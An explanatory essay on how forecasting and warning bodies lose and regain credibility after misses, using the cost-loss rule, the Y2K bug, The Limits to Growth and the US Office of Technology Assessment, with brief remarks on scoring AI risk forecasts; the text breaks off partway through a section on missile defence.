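# How Warning Institutions Lose and Regain Credibility After Forecast Misses, and What This Implies for AI Risk Warnings

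## What warning institutions do, and when a forecast counts as wrong

A warning institution is a body whose work includes telling decision-makers or the public about harms that may come. Weather services and volcano observatories do this every day. Others look years or decades ahead, including groups that build computer models of the world economy, offices that assess new technology for a legislature, energy agencies, the United Nations' climate panel, and health agencies that watch for pandemics. More recently, a loose collection of institutes, companies and individual forecasters has begun to warn about artificial intelligence. Few of these bodies can compel anyone to act, so they depend on credibility, which is an audience's readiness to believe a source and act on what it says. A body can lose credibility even when its forecasts are accurate, or keep it for years when they are not.

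Many disputes about failed predictions start when people confuse forecasts, scenarios and warnings. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability, such as a 30% chance that the river floods the town by the end of March. A scenario describes what would follow from stated assumptions, without claiming that the assumptions will hold. For example, an engineer may calculate that if the dam fails, the water will reach the town in forty minutes. If the dam is still standing in ten years, that calculation was not wrong. A warning draws attention to a possible harm so that somebody will act. It may rest on a forecast or a scenario, and it can be sound even when the harm is unlikely.

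A false alarm is a warning of harm that does not occur. A missed event is a harm that arrives without a warning, or a change that forecasters had thought unlikely. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. A single outcome can contradict a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Roulston and Smith (2004) pointed out in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* that even perfect probability forecasts would produce "false" alarms. These alarms result from the arithmetic that meteorologists use to decide when a warning is worth giving.

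### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a harm has probability p and costs L to anyone without protection. Protection costs C, whether or not the harm comes, and prevents the whole loss. Someone who does not protect loses p × L on average, so protection is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, which is the same as p being greater than C/L.

Suppose protecting against a harm costs 1 (C) and suffering it unprotected costs 100 (L). Protection is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above C/L, or 1%, so a forecaster who sees a 2% chance should warn. Over a hundred such warnings, the harm occurs about twice. People who protect themselves every time spend 100 in total, while people who never do lose about 200. Acting on the warnings therefore halves the total cost, even though about 98 of them are false alarms.

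Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, also argues on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet that if losing the flock to a wolf is a hundred times worse than answering an alarm, up to 99 false alarms are justified. Grace worries that people who see real dangers in AI keep quiet because they expect to get only one alarm. But Grace doesn't want to excuse alarmists either, since someone who always gives low probabilities can never be shown to be wrong, and proposes detailed, scored track records to tell good lookouts from bad ones.

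*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to machine-learning forecasts from seismic records at five volcanoes. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the paper's reconstruction included 40 false alarms and still cut losses by about 90%, because closing a hiking trail costs little. That figure rests on one eruption and assumes the authorities would have closed the trails every time. At Ruapehu in New Zealand, however, the cumulative cost of acting on forecasts overtook the cost of doing nothing late in the record, because of a long stretch without a disaster. Such quiet periods can make a warning system look like a waste of money for much of the time, even if it pays for itself over decades.

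All this assumes that people will keep responding to warnings however many false alarms they get. Roulston and Smith roughly priced the choice in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, comparing an hour of six villagers' time with the loss of three sheep, and got a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. At that ratio, the boy should have shouted whenever the chance of a wolf was at least 10%. The villagers should have tolerated up to nine false alarms in ten, but they stopped responding when about two in three were false.

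Roulston and Smith added a compliance rate, the chance that people act on a warning, and assumed that it falls as the forecaster warns at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, compliance equals the warning threshold: if the forecaster warns at 60% and above, 60% of people act, and if the forecaster warns at 1% and above, 1% do. If the threshold is w and forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of all harm that falls above the threshold is 1 − w², and the share of people who act is w. When protection is very cheap, the best threshold maximizes w × (1 − w²), which gives 1/√3, or about 58%. The ordinary rule would put it close to zero. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which is close to this result but hard to defend under the ordinary rule.

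The 58% figure, though, assumes a severe loss of patience. With a milder loss and a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, the best threshold was about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cut the expected cost by more than half. For rare events and very impatient audiences, the gain from a higher threshold shrank to less than 5%, because such audiences respond only to near-certain forecasts and rare disasters are hardly ever forecast with near certainty. Warnings of catastrophe look most like this last case, so the model gives little support for withholding them until the institution feels confident. How steeply compliance really falls is an empirical question, and Ardid and colleagues describe the evidence for a cry-wolf effect, a drop in trust or compliance after false alarms, as mixed.

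Roulston and Smith advised forecasters to publish the probability and let users compare it with their own costs. A forecaster who issues only a "warning" or "no warning" has to guess users' costs and their tolerance for false alarms, and users can't see that guess.

### How little one non-event proves

Suppose one forecaster gives a harm a 10% chance of occurring this year, another gives it 1%, and it does not occur. The first had put 90% on that outcome and the second 99%, so the result favours the second by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Somebody who had trusted the two equally should now favour the second by about 52 to 48. Reaching odds of ten to one would take about 24 independent non-events, because 1.1 multiplied by itself 24 times is roughly ten. For a rarer harm, with forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, it would take about 250.

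If the harm does happen, the ratio is 0.10/0.01, so a single event favors the first forecaster by ten to one. One disaster counts as much evidence as about two dozen quiet years, and perhaps more, because consecutive quiet years often have a common cause and so are not fully independent tests.

A confident forecaster should still lose a good deal of credibility after a miss. If one forecaster gave a 90% chance of harm within a year and a rival gave 10%, a year without harm is nine times as likely under the rival's forecast. This comparison is hard to make for the many warnings that give no probability, because after a miss critics can say the warning implied a high one while the forecaster says it implied a low one.

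### When the warning changes the outcome

The arithmetic so far has assumed that the forecast does not affect the outcome, but a warning is meant to change it. If people heed the warning and the protection works, a quiet year is equally likely whether the danger was large or small. The ratio of those two probabilities is exactly 1, so the outcome gives no information about who was right. Sociologists call such a forecast a self-defeating, or suicidal, prophecy. To find out who was right, one has to look at people who took no precautions or measure some part of the danger that the precautions did not affect.

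The year-2000 computer bug (Y2K) arose because programmers in the 1960s and 1970s stored years as two digits to save expensive memory. Many systems would therefore read 2000 as 1900 and get ages, expiry dates and sorting wrong, possibly all at the same moment. Firms and governments worldwide spent roughly $300 billion to $500 billion on finding and repairing the fault. Official forecasts covered a wide range of outcomes. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, as saying in June 1998 that it might prove "a bump in the road" or set off a major worldwide recession. By March 1999 the committee expected only a bump in the United States and the worst trouble abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. On 1 January 2000 there were minor failures, such as jammed bus-ticket machines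 in Australia.

*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas 2017) gives the fullest case that the repairs mattered. Martyn Thomas led Deloitte's international work on the bug, so he is an interested party, but his evidence is specific. Engineers found that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. When a Swedish utility set a reactor's computers forward to January 2000, they shut the reactor down. About one in ten Visa card terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Some faults still got through. From January 2000, software in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's dates of birth, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

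The Australian economist John Quiggin disputed this in *The Y2K scare* (2005), pointing to those who had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, as did a great many small businesses and schools. None of them had much trouble. Quiggin also pointed out that many organisations had entered their 2000 financial year during 1999, and that the consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of all failures to occur before the new year. Nobody reported a failure of a critical system in those months, so by late 1999 the sensible forecast was for almost none. Outside a few critical systems, Quiggin would have waited and fixed whatever broke. To his credit, he had published this view in 1999, before the outcome was known.

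Defenders of the repairs answer that people who did nothing still had some protection. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software patches went out worldwide and covered them too. Thomas adds that the price of repairing a line of code fell from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few pennies, thanks to tools that the early starters had paid for. Italy is also a poor control group, because it did spend money on repairs. Thomas quotes figures that put its 1999 spending at $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. Quiggin's reply to the free-riding argument still has some force. Somebody had to build the tools, but if a late and cheap effort was enough for Italy, Australia could have made one as well.

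Repairs can hardly explain the error in Y2K forecasts for embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, projections had 2–3% of these chips failing. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The committee also said it was surprised by how few problems occurred abroad, but held that the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had justified the spending. The forecasts about chips and foreign countries were therefore wrong, though the wider warning may well have been right about card networks and missile batteries.

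Under the cost-loss rule, the case for preparing for the millennium bug depended on what a failure would do. When a clerk can correct a wrong invoice the next morning, L is small and waiting is correct, but for a reactor or a hospital laboratory L is enormous. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, took roughly this view in the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, saying that without preparation "lots of stuff would have broken", most of it minor and easy to repair. Yet much the same warning went to everyone, including offices that checked their microwave ovens. According to *A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002), the usual defence afterwards was that the money had been worth spending "just to be on the safe side", which follows the reasoning of the cost-loss rule but gives no figures.

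Quiggin blames the incentives. An official who advised waiting would have been blamed for any failure, while one who advised repairs could credit them if nothing happened. Anthony Finkelstein, a software engineer at University College London, told the BBC that this was the logic of a man selling tiger repellent in a London high street. He also complained that nobody had measured how often computer systems fail in an ordinary week. Nobody did a proper evaluation later, either. The Australian government's 17-page account of its programme had no cost-benefit analysis. Looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, Quiggin found that hardly anyone had changed their mind. Thomas complains that people now cite the bug as a reason to ignore experts on climate change.

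### Warnings that nobody can confirm

People could at least check warnings about the year-2000 bug by looking at offices that had not prepared for it. Warnings of human extinction allow no such check. If one comes true, nobody will be left to record that it was correct, so every such warning on the public record is either still pending or appears false, whatever the true odds were.

Ordinary scoring does little to identify forecasters who dismiss rare risks. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 0% about a risk that is really 1% does worse than one who says 1% by an average of 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too small to notice in a tournament. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues more generally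 that the usual measures barely penalize people who ignore rare and enormous harms.

Forecasters can still be judged on intermediate predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that no one can be calibrated on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, because it happens at most once. The review instead proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running score for each type of forecaster. The closest example so far is a tournament on existential risk that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts on the risks, and the others were superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion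 Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Those results give no reason to favor either group's forecasts about extinction.

To judge forecasters before the outcomes were known, the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, hoping that people who could do so understood the opposing arguments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the best fifth put it at 1.1% and the worst fifth at 32%. This is some evidence for the lower numbers, but not much. Predicting opinions is a different skill from predicting events, and a forecaster whose own view is near the average can score well just by assuming that everyone else agrees.

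Intermediate predictions can test only part of a forecast. A warning about AI might claim that systems will gain certain abilities by a certain year, that companies will deploy them widely, that the systems will then escape control, and that people will be unable to recover. Observers can check the early steps as they come due, but a forecaster who gets all of those right may still be wrong about the last one, for which no track record can exist. However, repeated misses on the early steps are a fair reason to doubt the rest.

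### How standing is lost

Some institutions lose standing because they were wrong. The International Energy Agency's projections for solar power were too low year after year, and anyone could check them against the panels installed. Others lose standing over errors that people wrongly attribute to them, as when critics read a scenario as a forecast or remember a date that nobody gave. This happened to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of population and resources. An institution can also come under political attack for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy, as the US Office of Technology Assessment did before Congress closed it in 1995. In real cases, these causes overlap. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change made a real mistake when it gave a false date for the melting of the Himalayan glaciers, and its opponents then used that mistake against findings that had nothing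 to do with glaciers.

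## The Limits to Growth and the predictions it was said to have made

In 1968 the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei brought together the Club of Rome, an informal association of businesspeople, scientists and civil servants. Its members thought that poverty, pollution, urban sprawl and unemployment were parts of a single problem, which governments could not solve piece by piece. In June 1970 they invited Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to explain system dynamics, his method for simulating how the parts of a factory or a city affect each other over time. Within a month he had a rough model of the world. The Club then set up a one-year study at MIT with $250,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation, according to *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976). Forrester's colleague Dennis Meadows led the team, and his wife, the biophysicist Donella Meadows,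 drafted the popular account of its results.

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), published in March 1972, concluded that if existing trends continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years. The most probable result was a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity. This forecast is conditional, and its deadline is 2072. The book did not predict that the world would run out of oil by about 1992, although critics have often cited this as its failed prediction. People constructed that prediction from a number printed in the book.

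### How World3 works

The team's model, World3, follows five quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. Population and capital can each drive their own growth, because people have children who later have children, and factories produce goods used to build more factories. Population grows only while births exceed deaths, and capital grows only while investment exceeds wear.

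Food, pollution and resources connect these two loops. Industry supplies farms with tractors and fertilizer, and the amount of food per person affects the death rate. Industry and farming also release pollution, which shortens lives and reduces harvests after a delay. Factories use up resources, and as the best ores run out, miners need more capital to extract each ton, which leaves less for investment elsewhere. Rising incomes make people want smaller families, but the team assumed that this could take a generation or two. Because of these delays, population and industry can pass a limit well before anyone feels the effects. Meadows and colleagues compared this to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed.

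For the standard run, the team assumed no great change in human values or in how the world economy works. They gave the model enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. In the run, industry grows until extracting resources takes so much capital that investment can no longer keep up with depreciation. The industrial base then collapses, along with the farms and hospitals that depend on it. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as the death rate climbs. A commentary on Resilience, a website about environmental limits, dates the downturn in industrial output to the mid-2020s and the start of the population decline to the mid-2030s, but Meadows and colleagues wrote that the exact timing was "not meaningful".

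The team then loosened the limits one after another. With twice the resources, pollution ended growth instead. Recycling and cheap nuclear energy removed the resource shortage, but pollution still caused a collapse. When the team also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, food ran short. Doubling crop yields as well made industry expand so fast that pollution returned. Perfect birth control only delayed the food crisis by about 20 years. Even with all these changes together, growth ended before 2100. The team could avoid a collapse only by assuming that people deliberately stopped the growth of both population and capital. In one such run, the world's average income settled at about half the American average of the time.

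Meadows and colleagues took care to explain that these runs were meant to show the general shape of the future, much as anyone can predict that a ball thrown upwards will slow down, stop and fall without knowing how high it will go. They deliberately left the vertical scales off their graphs. "None of these computer outputs is a prediction," they wrote, emphasizing the point "just one more time".

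### The table of mineral reserves

The trouble came from an earlier chapter, which doesn't use World3. It contains a table of 19 minerals and fuels, with figures from the US Bureau of Mines. For each one, the table shows how long known reserves would last if the world kept using them at the current rate, and how long they would last if use kept growing.

The second figure comes from a short formula. Suppose the world uses one unit of a mineral this year and has s units in reserve, so that the reserve would last s years at constant use. If use grows continuously at a rate r, total use after T years is (e^(rT) − 1)/r. The reserve runs out when this total equals s, which gives

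T = ln(rs + 1)/r.

For oil, the table lists known reserves of 455 billion barrels, a constant-use lifetime of 31 years and average growth of 3.9% a year. So rs is 0.039 × 31, or 1.209. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives about 0.793, and dividing by 0.039 gives 20.3 years. With five times the reserves, rs is 6.045 and the lifetime is 50.1 years. Meadows and colleagues printed 20 and 50. The table was meant to show this effect, in which five times as much oil lasts only two and a half times as long.

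| Resource | Years left at constant use | Growth in use per year | Years left if use keeps growing | The same, with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 | 29 |
| Zinc | 23 | 2.9% | 18 | 50 |
| Oil | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 4.7% | 22 | 49 |
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95 | 154 |

Adding the figures in the fourth column to 1972 gives the years when each resource would run out: 1981 for gold, 1990 for zinc and 1992 for oil. These dates are predictions only if we assume that nobody would find more of these minerals and that rising prices would not slow demand. Meadows and colleagues assumed neither, and a few pages later they wrote that actual availability would depend on factors "much more complicated" than either index could express.

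But even the last column fails as a forecast, since it has oil running out in 2022 and gold in 2001. Known reserves are a poor guide to what is in the ground, because they include only what companies have already found and can extract at a profit, and companies keep looking. The world has burned far more than 455 billion barrels of oil since 1972, and its proven reserves are larger now than they were then.

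The growth rate also matters more than the table suggests. If demand for oil had grown by 1% a year instead of 3.9%, the same formula would give 27 years for known reserves and 94 years for five times as much. Demand slowed after the oil price rises of the 1970s. A formula with a fixed r cannot account for this slowdown, and economists made the same omission central to their complaint about the whole study.

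### What the serious critics said

In a New York Times review also titled *The Limits to Growth*, Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972) argued that the team had fixed the result in advance. In World3, the demands of industry and population grow exponentially, while technology can at most double resources, double crop yields and cut pollution by three quarters. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed limit, so the collapse follows from the assumptions and can be predicted without a computer. The reviewers also objected that the projections of resource use left out prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less of it or switch to something else, and mining companies look harder for new deposits.

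Researchers at the University of Sussex made a similar case at greater length in *Models of Doom* (1973), a book by 13 authors. MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, quotes their finding that continuous technical progress in every part of the model had the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes". They also thought the model was based on too little data. Nobody had measured how global pollution affects harvests, for example, so they called the relationship in the model arbitrary. They did accept that physical limits to growth exist, and at least one of them, William Page, understood that the MIT team was "not attempting to predict the future".

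The Yale economist William Nordhaus went further in 1973 when he attacked Forrester's earlier world model, complaining that it had 43 variables and that Forrester had not drawn a single relationship from real data. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the MIT work, describes the exchange in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Nordhaus had tested one equation, which linked birth rates to living standards, against figures for real countries and found that it fit badly. Forrester replied that birth rates in the model also depend on food, crowding and pollution, and that the complete model did reproduce the pattern in the data. This seems a fair answer on birth rates, but it doesn't show that the other equations were right. Forrester's reply appeared in a less prominent journal than the attack, and Bardi thinks few people read it.

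The MIT team had two main answers to the complaint about technology. The first was that they had not forgotten it. The book includes a separate model of chromium with prices, better mining methods and substitutes, in which the metal remains affordable for 125 years, compared with 95 years in the simple formula. Doubling the reserves adds only another 20 years. Their second answer was that technology costs money and arrives late. MacNeil quotes them as refusing to treat it as a "cost free, purely beneficial, miraculous force". They added that if the Sussex group put exponentially improving technology into a model, endless growth was an unsurprising result.

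This last point is correct, but it applies to both sides. Each side's forecast followed from what it assumed about technology, and only events could show which assumption was better. The economists have done better on minerals so far, but Passell and colleagues were too optimistic about nuclear fusion. They expected it to provide almost unlimited energy within about 50 years, and in 2022 no fusion plant was supplying electricity.

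Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, wrote that technical change and markets had persuaded many people that scarce minerals would not hold back growth much. But he conceded that economists could not promise the same for the environment, where companies often pay nothing for the damage they do. He reported that environmental economists by then thought limits were more likely to come from waste, or from governments that failed to control it. He also warned that past false alarms did not mean there was no danger.

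### The bet on metal prices

The economist Julian Simon was so confident in substitution and discovery that he offered to bet on them. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had written *The Population Bomb* and had no part in the MIT study, accepted with two colleagues. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the metals' total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

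The bet didn't test whether Simon was right about scarcity, although people often cite the result as proof that he was. Metal prices swing with wars and recessions as well as with scarcity, so one decade of prices is weak evidence for either man's theory. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later replayed the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. The bet's great strength was that its terms were clear and both sides accepted who had won.

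### How a table became a prophecy

The misreading began within about a month of the book's publication, when Passell and colleagues reviewed it. They wrote that reserves of "silver, tungsten, mercury, etc." run out within 40 years in the first World3 scenario. World3 could not have produced this result, because it treats all minerals and fuels as a single generalized resource. The reviewers probably took the figure from the table, where tungsten lasts 40 years at constant use and silver and mercury last less than 20.

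Later accounts misrepresented the book even more. Donella Meadows collected several examples in a 1995 column, republished on her institute's website in 2012. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook had written that the book projected the exhaustion of petroleum by the 1990s. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, had claimed in 1992 that the book's thesis was that modern society would perish by the 1980s. Meadows replied that the book "makes no absolute predictions", only "if, then" statements, and told readers to look it up. She had once asked Easterbrook how to stop the rumour. He told her that journalists relied on a database of old articles, so each repetition made the error easier to find. All she could do, he said, was wait for the next repetition and publish a correction.

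She was right about the 1980s and right that no run of the model had oil disappearing by the 1990s. But a reader who looked it up would find the number 20 beside petroleum in the book's table, and the surrounding text was less careful than she remembered. Meadows and colleagues called their index the "probable lifetime of each resource" if growth in use continued, and wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the present rate of growth. Readers can easily miss these conditions, and the warning that the real situation was more complicated comes after the table and several pages of discussion. Elsewhere the book says that without major change, growth would "certainly stop within the next century", which is hard to tell people while also telling them that a computer's output is not a prediction.

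The launch made a careful reading even less likely. Hecox describes how Potomac Associates, a new research organization that had acquired the rights, hired a public relations firm, as well as an editor and an illustrator to rework Donella Meadows's draft. Some members of the Club of Rome had already talked to the press about the results. On 2 March 1972, about 250 guests and a crowd of reporters attended a symposium at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, which the Xerox Corporation paid for. The Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm* (2023) reports that the organizers had first planned a meeting of a few dozen scientists. The popular summary became a bestseller before the team had finished its scientific report.

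This order of publication was damaging because it let critics say that a computer had predicted the end of growth and that nobody could inspect the equations. The Sussex group got technical papers only when Dennis and Donella Meadows visited in July, four months after the launch. But the missing report can't explain the story about oil, because the table, the formula and the sources for its inputs were all in the popular book. To make that error, someone only had to copy one column and leave out the conditions, as readers later left out the hedges in a well-known scenario about AI. The publicity helps explain why so many people held strong opinions about a book they had not read closely.

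Political interests also played a part. Donella Meadows recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Futures Terrible and Terrific* that the Soviet Union banned the book, President Nixon's staff investigated it and the oil company Mobil ran advertisements against its message. But the Club of Rome article quotes Elliot Richardson, a member of Nixon's cabinet, who pointed out that the United States already prepared for much less likely disasters. His point is an informal version of the cost-loss rule, and accepting it doesn't require believing that the standard run will come true.

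### Comparing the model with later data

*The Limits to Growth* projected a world population of 7 billion by about 2002. The actual population was then about 6.3 billion, and MacNeil notes that the world reached 7 billion roughly eight years late. The larger question is whether the world is following one of the model's curves.

In 2008, the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared three of the original scenarios from *The Limits to Growth* with data for 1970 to 2000 on population, food, services, industrial output, resources and pollution. In the standard scenario, growth ends in collapse. In the second, technology solves one problem after another, and in the third, people choose to limit growth. The standard scenario fitted best, and it still did in 2014, when Turner added another decade of data. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) used four scenarios, including one with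 twice the resources. The technology scenario and the doubled-resources scenario, in which pollution causes a collapse, fitted best. Both showed growth stopping within about a decade.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024) adjusted the settings of a 2005 version of the model, such as how long factories last and how slowly pollution spreads, until its output matched the historical data more closely. The adjusted model still showed overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, though most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later.

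These alarming-sounding results are much weaker evidence about a collapse than about the growth that comes before it. In nearly every version of World3, population and industry rise together for decades, and the curves separate only around the turning point. Data from before then are about equally likely under each scenario, so they do little to distinguish the scenarios, just as one year without an event does little to distinguish a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. Herrington acknowledged that the differences in fit were "rarely big and sometimes insignificant". Plain continued growth was not among the four scenarios, so the comparison could not have favoured it.

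The same weakness was there from the start. In a news story in Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976), Dennis Meadows defends the model's numbers by saying that the model matches the trends from 1900 to 1970. But the standard run had used up only about 5% of its resources by 1970, so a match over those years could not show what happens when resources run low. Meadows and colleagues also wrote that the model was valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins, because people would surely change their behaviour after that, so even a perfect fit today would not make the downward half of the curves more reliable.

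Measurement is also a problem. *Understanding Global Systems Today* (Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues, 2015) points out that nonrenewable resources and persistent pollution, the two quantities that cause most of the collapses, are hard to assess with the available data. For both, researchers have to rely on substitutes such as carbon dioxide levels. Recalibration doesn't settle the matter either. Meadows and colleagues said in 1972 that the model's behavior depends much more on the structure of its feedback loops than on the exact numbers. If so, changing the numbers will usually change when the collapse happens but not prevent it.

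The 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, provides a tougher test because one of its curves turned down early. Nordhaus reported that in its baseline run, food production per head peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% over three decades. Actual food production per head has risen. The baseline assumed that the world would continue without major policy changes, which is roughly what happened, so this miss is harder to excuse than the one about oil. Supporters can still answer that the dates were never meant to be exact. That is consistent with what the team had always said, but it leaves very little that anyone could test within a working lifetime.

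### Who trusts the study now

The study had a poor reputation for a long time. The agronomist Norman Borlaug said its "dreadful picture" had not come true in an Associated Press retrospective that ran in the Los Angeles Times, *25 Years After ‘Limits to Growth,’ the Earth Betters the Experts*. Many economists still agree. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, still quotes the economist Robert Solow's verdict that such models are "worthless as science and as guides to public policy".

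*The Limits to Growth* has regained credibility mainly among people who study the environment. A journal of industrial ecology published the comparisons by Herrington and by Nebel and colleagues. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, from the critical newsletter eoinaldo, quotes Johan Rockström, a leading Earth-system scientist, calling Dennis Meadows "one of my top heroes in the world". Rockström praised Meadows for founding a way of modelling the planet, and noted that Meadows always denied making predictions.

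Some sympathetic readers judge the forecasts more harshly. The science writer Brian Hayes (2012) worked through the model's 150 equations and gained no confidence in its predictive power. Petter Holme, in *50 years of limits to growth*, admires the study as pioneering social science but calls it a failure as a book about the future, because it warned mainly of famine and toxic chemicals and barely mentioned global warming. Holme sees no shame in that failure but objects to admirers who reinterpret the book as having been right, because the public takes scientists' words at face value.

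A few supporters have now dropped the old defence. A blog post about the recalibrated model, *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, repeats that models are not predictions, but then argues that the world is getting close to the point where people could forecast a collapse as they forecast the path of a tropical storm. If industrial output is still growing in the late 2030s, supporters will find it much harder to answer that the collapse was only a scenario.

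## The closing of the US Office of Technology Assessment

In October 1972, seven months after the launch of *The Limits to Growth*, the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to give it early notice of the possible benefits and harms of new technologies. The office produced about 750 studies over 23 years before Congress ended its funding in 1995. Legislators who wanted to close it said that it was slow, that other agencies could do the same work and that Congress should cut its own spending. Many of them also thought it leaned left. A missed forecast did not cause the closure, and Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the funding bill in the House, told colleagues that the office had "done a good job".

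### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s Congress had to vote on Moon rockets, missile defences and a supersonic airliner, and it got much of its technical advice from the president's agencies. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, wanted independent advice. His larger aim was to create a body that would foresee the harmful side effects of technology, especially on the environment.

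Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, argues that Congress's rivalry with the president did more to get the office created than Daddario's larger aim did. Critics had derided the plan as "technology harassment", and the economist Larry Ruff had told the subcommittee that nobody could work out all the effects of a technology, even an old one. Supporters therefore talked less about steering technology and more about giving Congress better information. The House passed the bill by 256 votes to 118, with Republicans almost evenly split. One opponent, H.R. Gross of Iowa, called the new body "one more boondoggling board". He asked why the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, couldn't hire a few experts instead, and Packard made much the same argument 23 years later.

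### How the office tried to stay neutral

A board of six senators and six representatives oversaw the office, with three members from each party in each chamber, and the chair alternated between the chambers. Ordinary members of Congress could not order a full assessment. Most requests came from committee chairs, and the office also asked for the consent of the committee's senior member from the other party. The board then had to approve the project.

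Warner (1984) described the rest of the procedure in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A small staff team wrote each assessment with help from contractors. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists and representatives of industry, labour and consumers, usually met three times to criticize the work. Up to 100 outsiders might review a draft, and the board approved the final text. Each assessment took one to two years and cost about $500,000.

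The office's reports set out several policy options and their likely consequences, and left the choice to Congress. In 1972 some members had worried that unelected experts would start making policy, and the bill's sponsors had promised them that the office would not make recommendations. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, says in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the office broke this promise only in its first assessment and soon recognized the mistake. Some readers found the lists of options frustrating. *Science and Congress*, a long history of the office in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, quotes a leading congressman who wanted "clear strategic advice" instead.

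The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in his 1996 book *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* that the office stayed neutral to survive. It had to satisfy legislators from both parties and both chambers, so it was safest if none of them could say it had worked for the other side. A president's adviser, by contrast, has one boss and can prosper by helping that boss win arguments.

In the Office of Technology Assessment's early years, members of its board placed their own aides on the staff. In May 1977 Daddario, the office's first director, abruptly resigned, and newspapers reported that Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the board, had pushed him out to install a longtime aide. Both men denied it. A Republican board member resigned anyway, complaining that Kennedy ran the office alone.

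The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, took hiring away from the board. When a senator threatened to halve the budget, Peterson replied that he would rather have "half the budget and a credible organization". This worked, but Peterson, an outspoken environmentalist, left in 1979 after a quarrel over his plan to study population growth. His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, kept the independent staff and went back to answering the committees' questions. Even Warner, writing as a critic, thought the reforms had revived the office and that it had slowly won acceptance.

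### The paper on missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research to end the threat from nuclear missiles. The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, became known as Star Wars. The office hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at MIT who later became Secretary of Defense, to study whether lasers and other beam weapons could destroy Soviet missiles from space.

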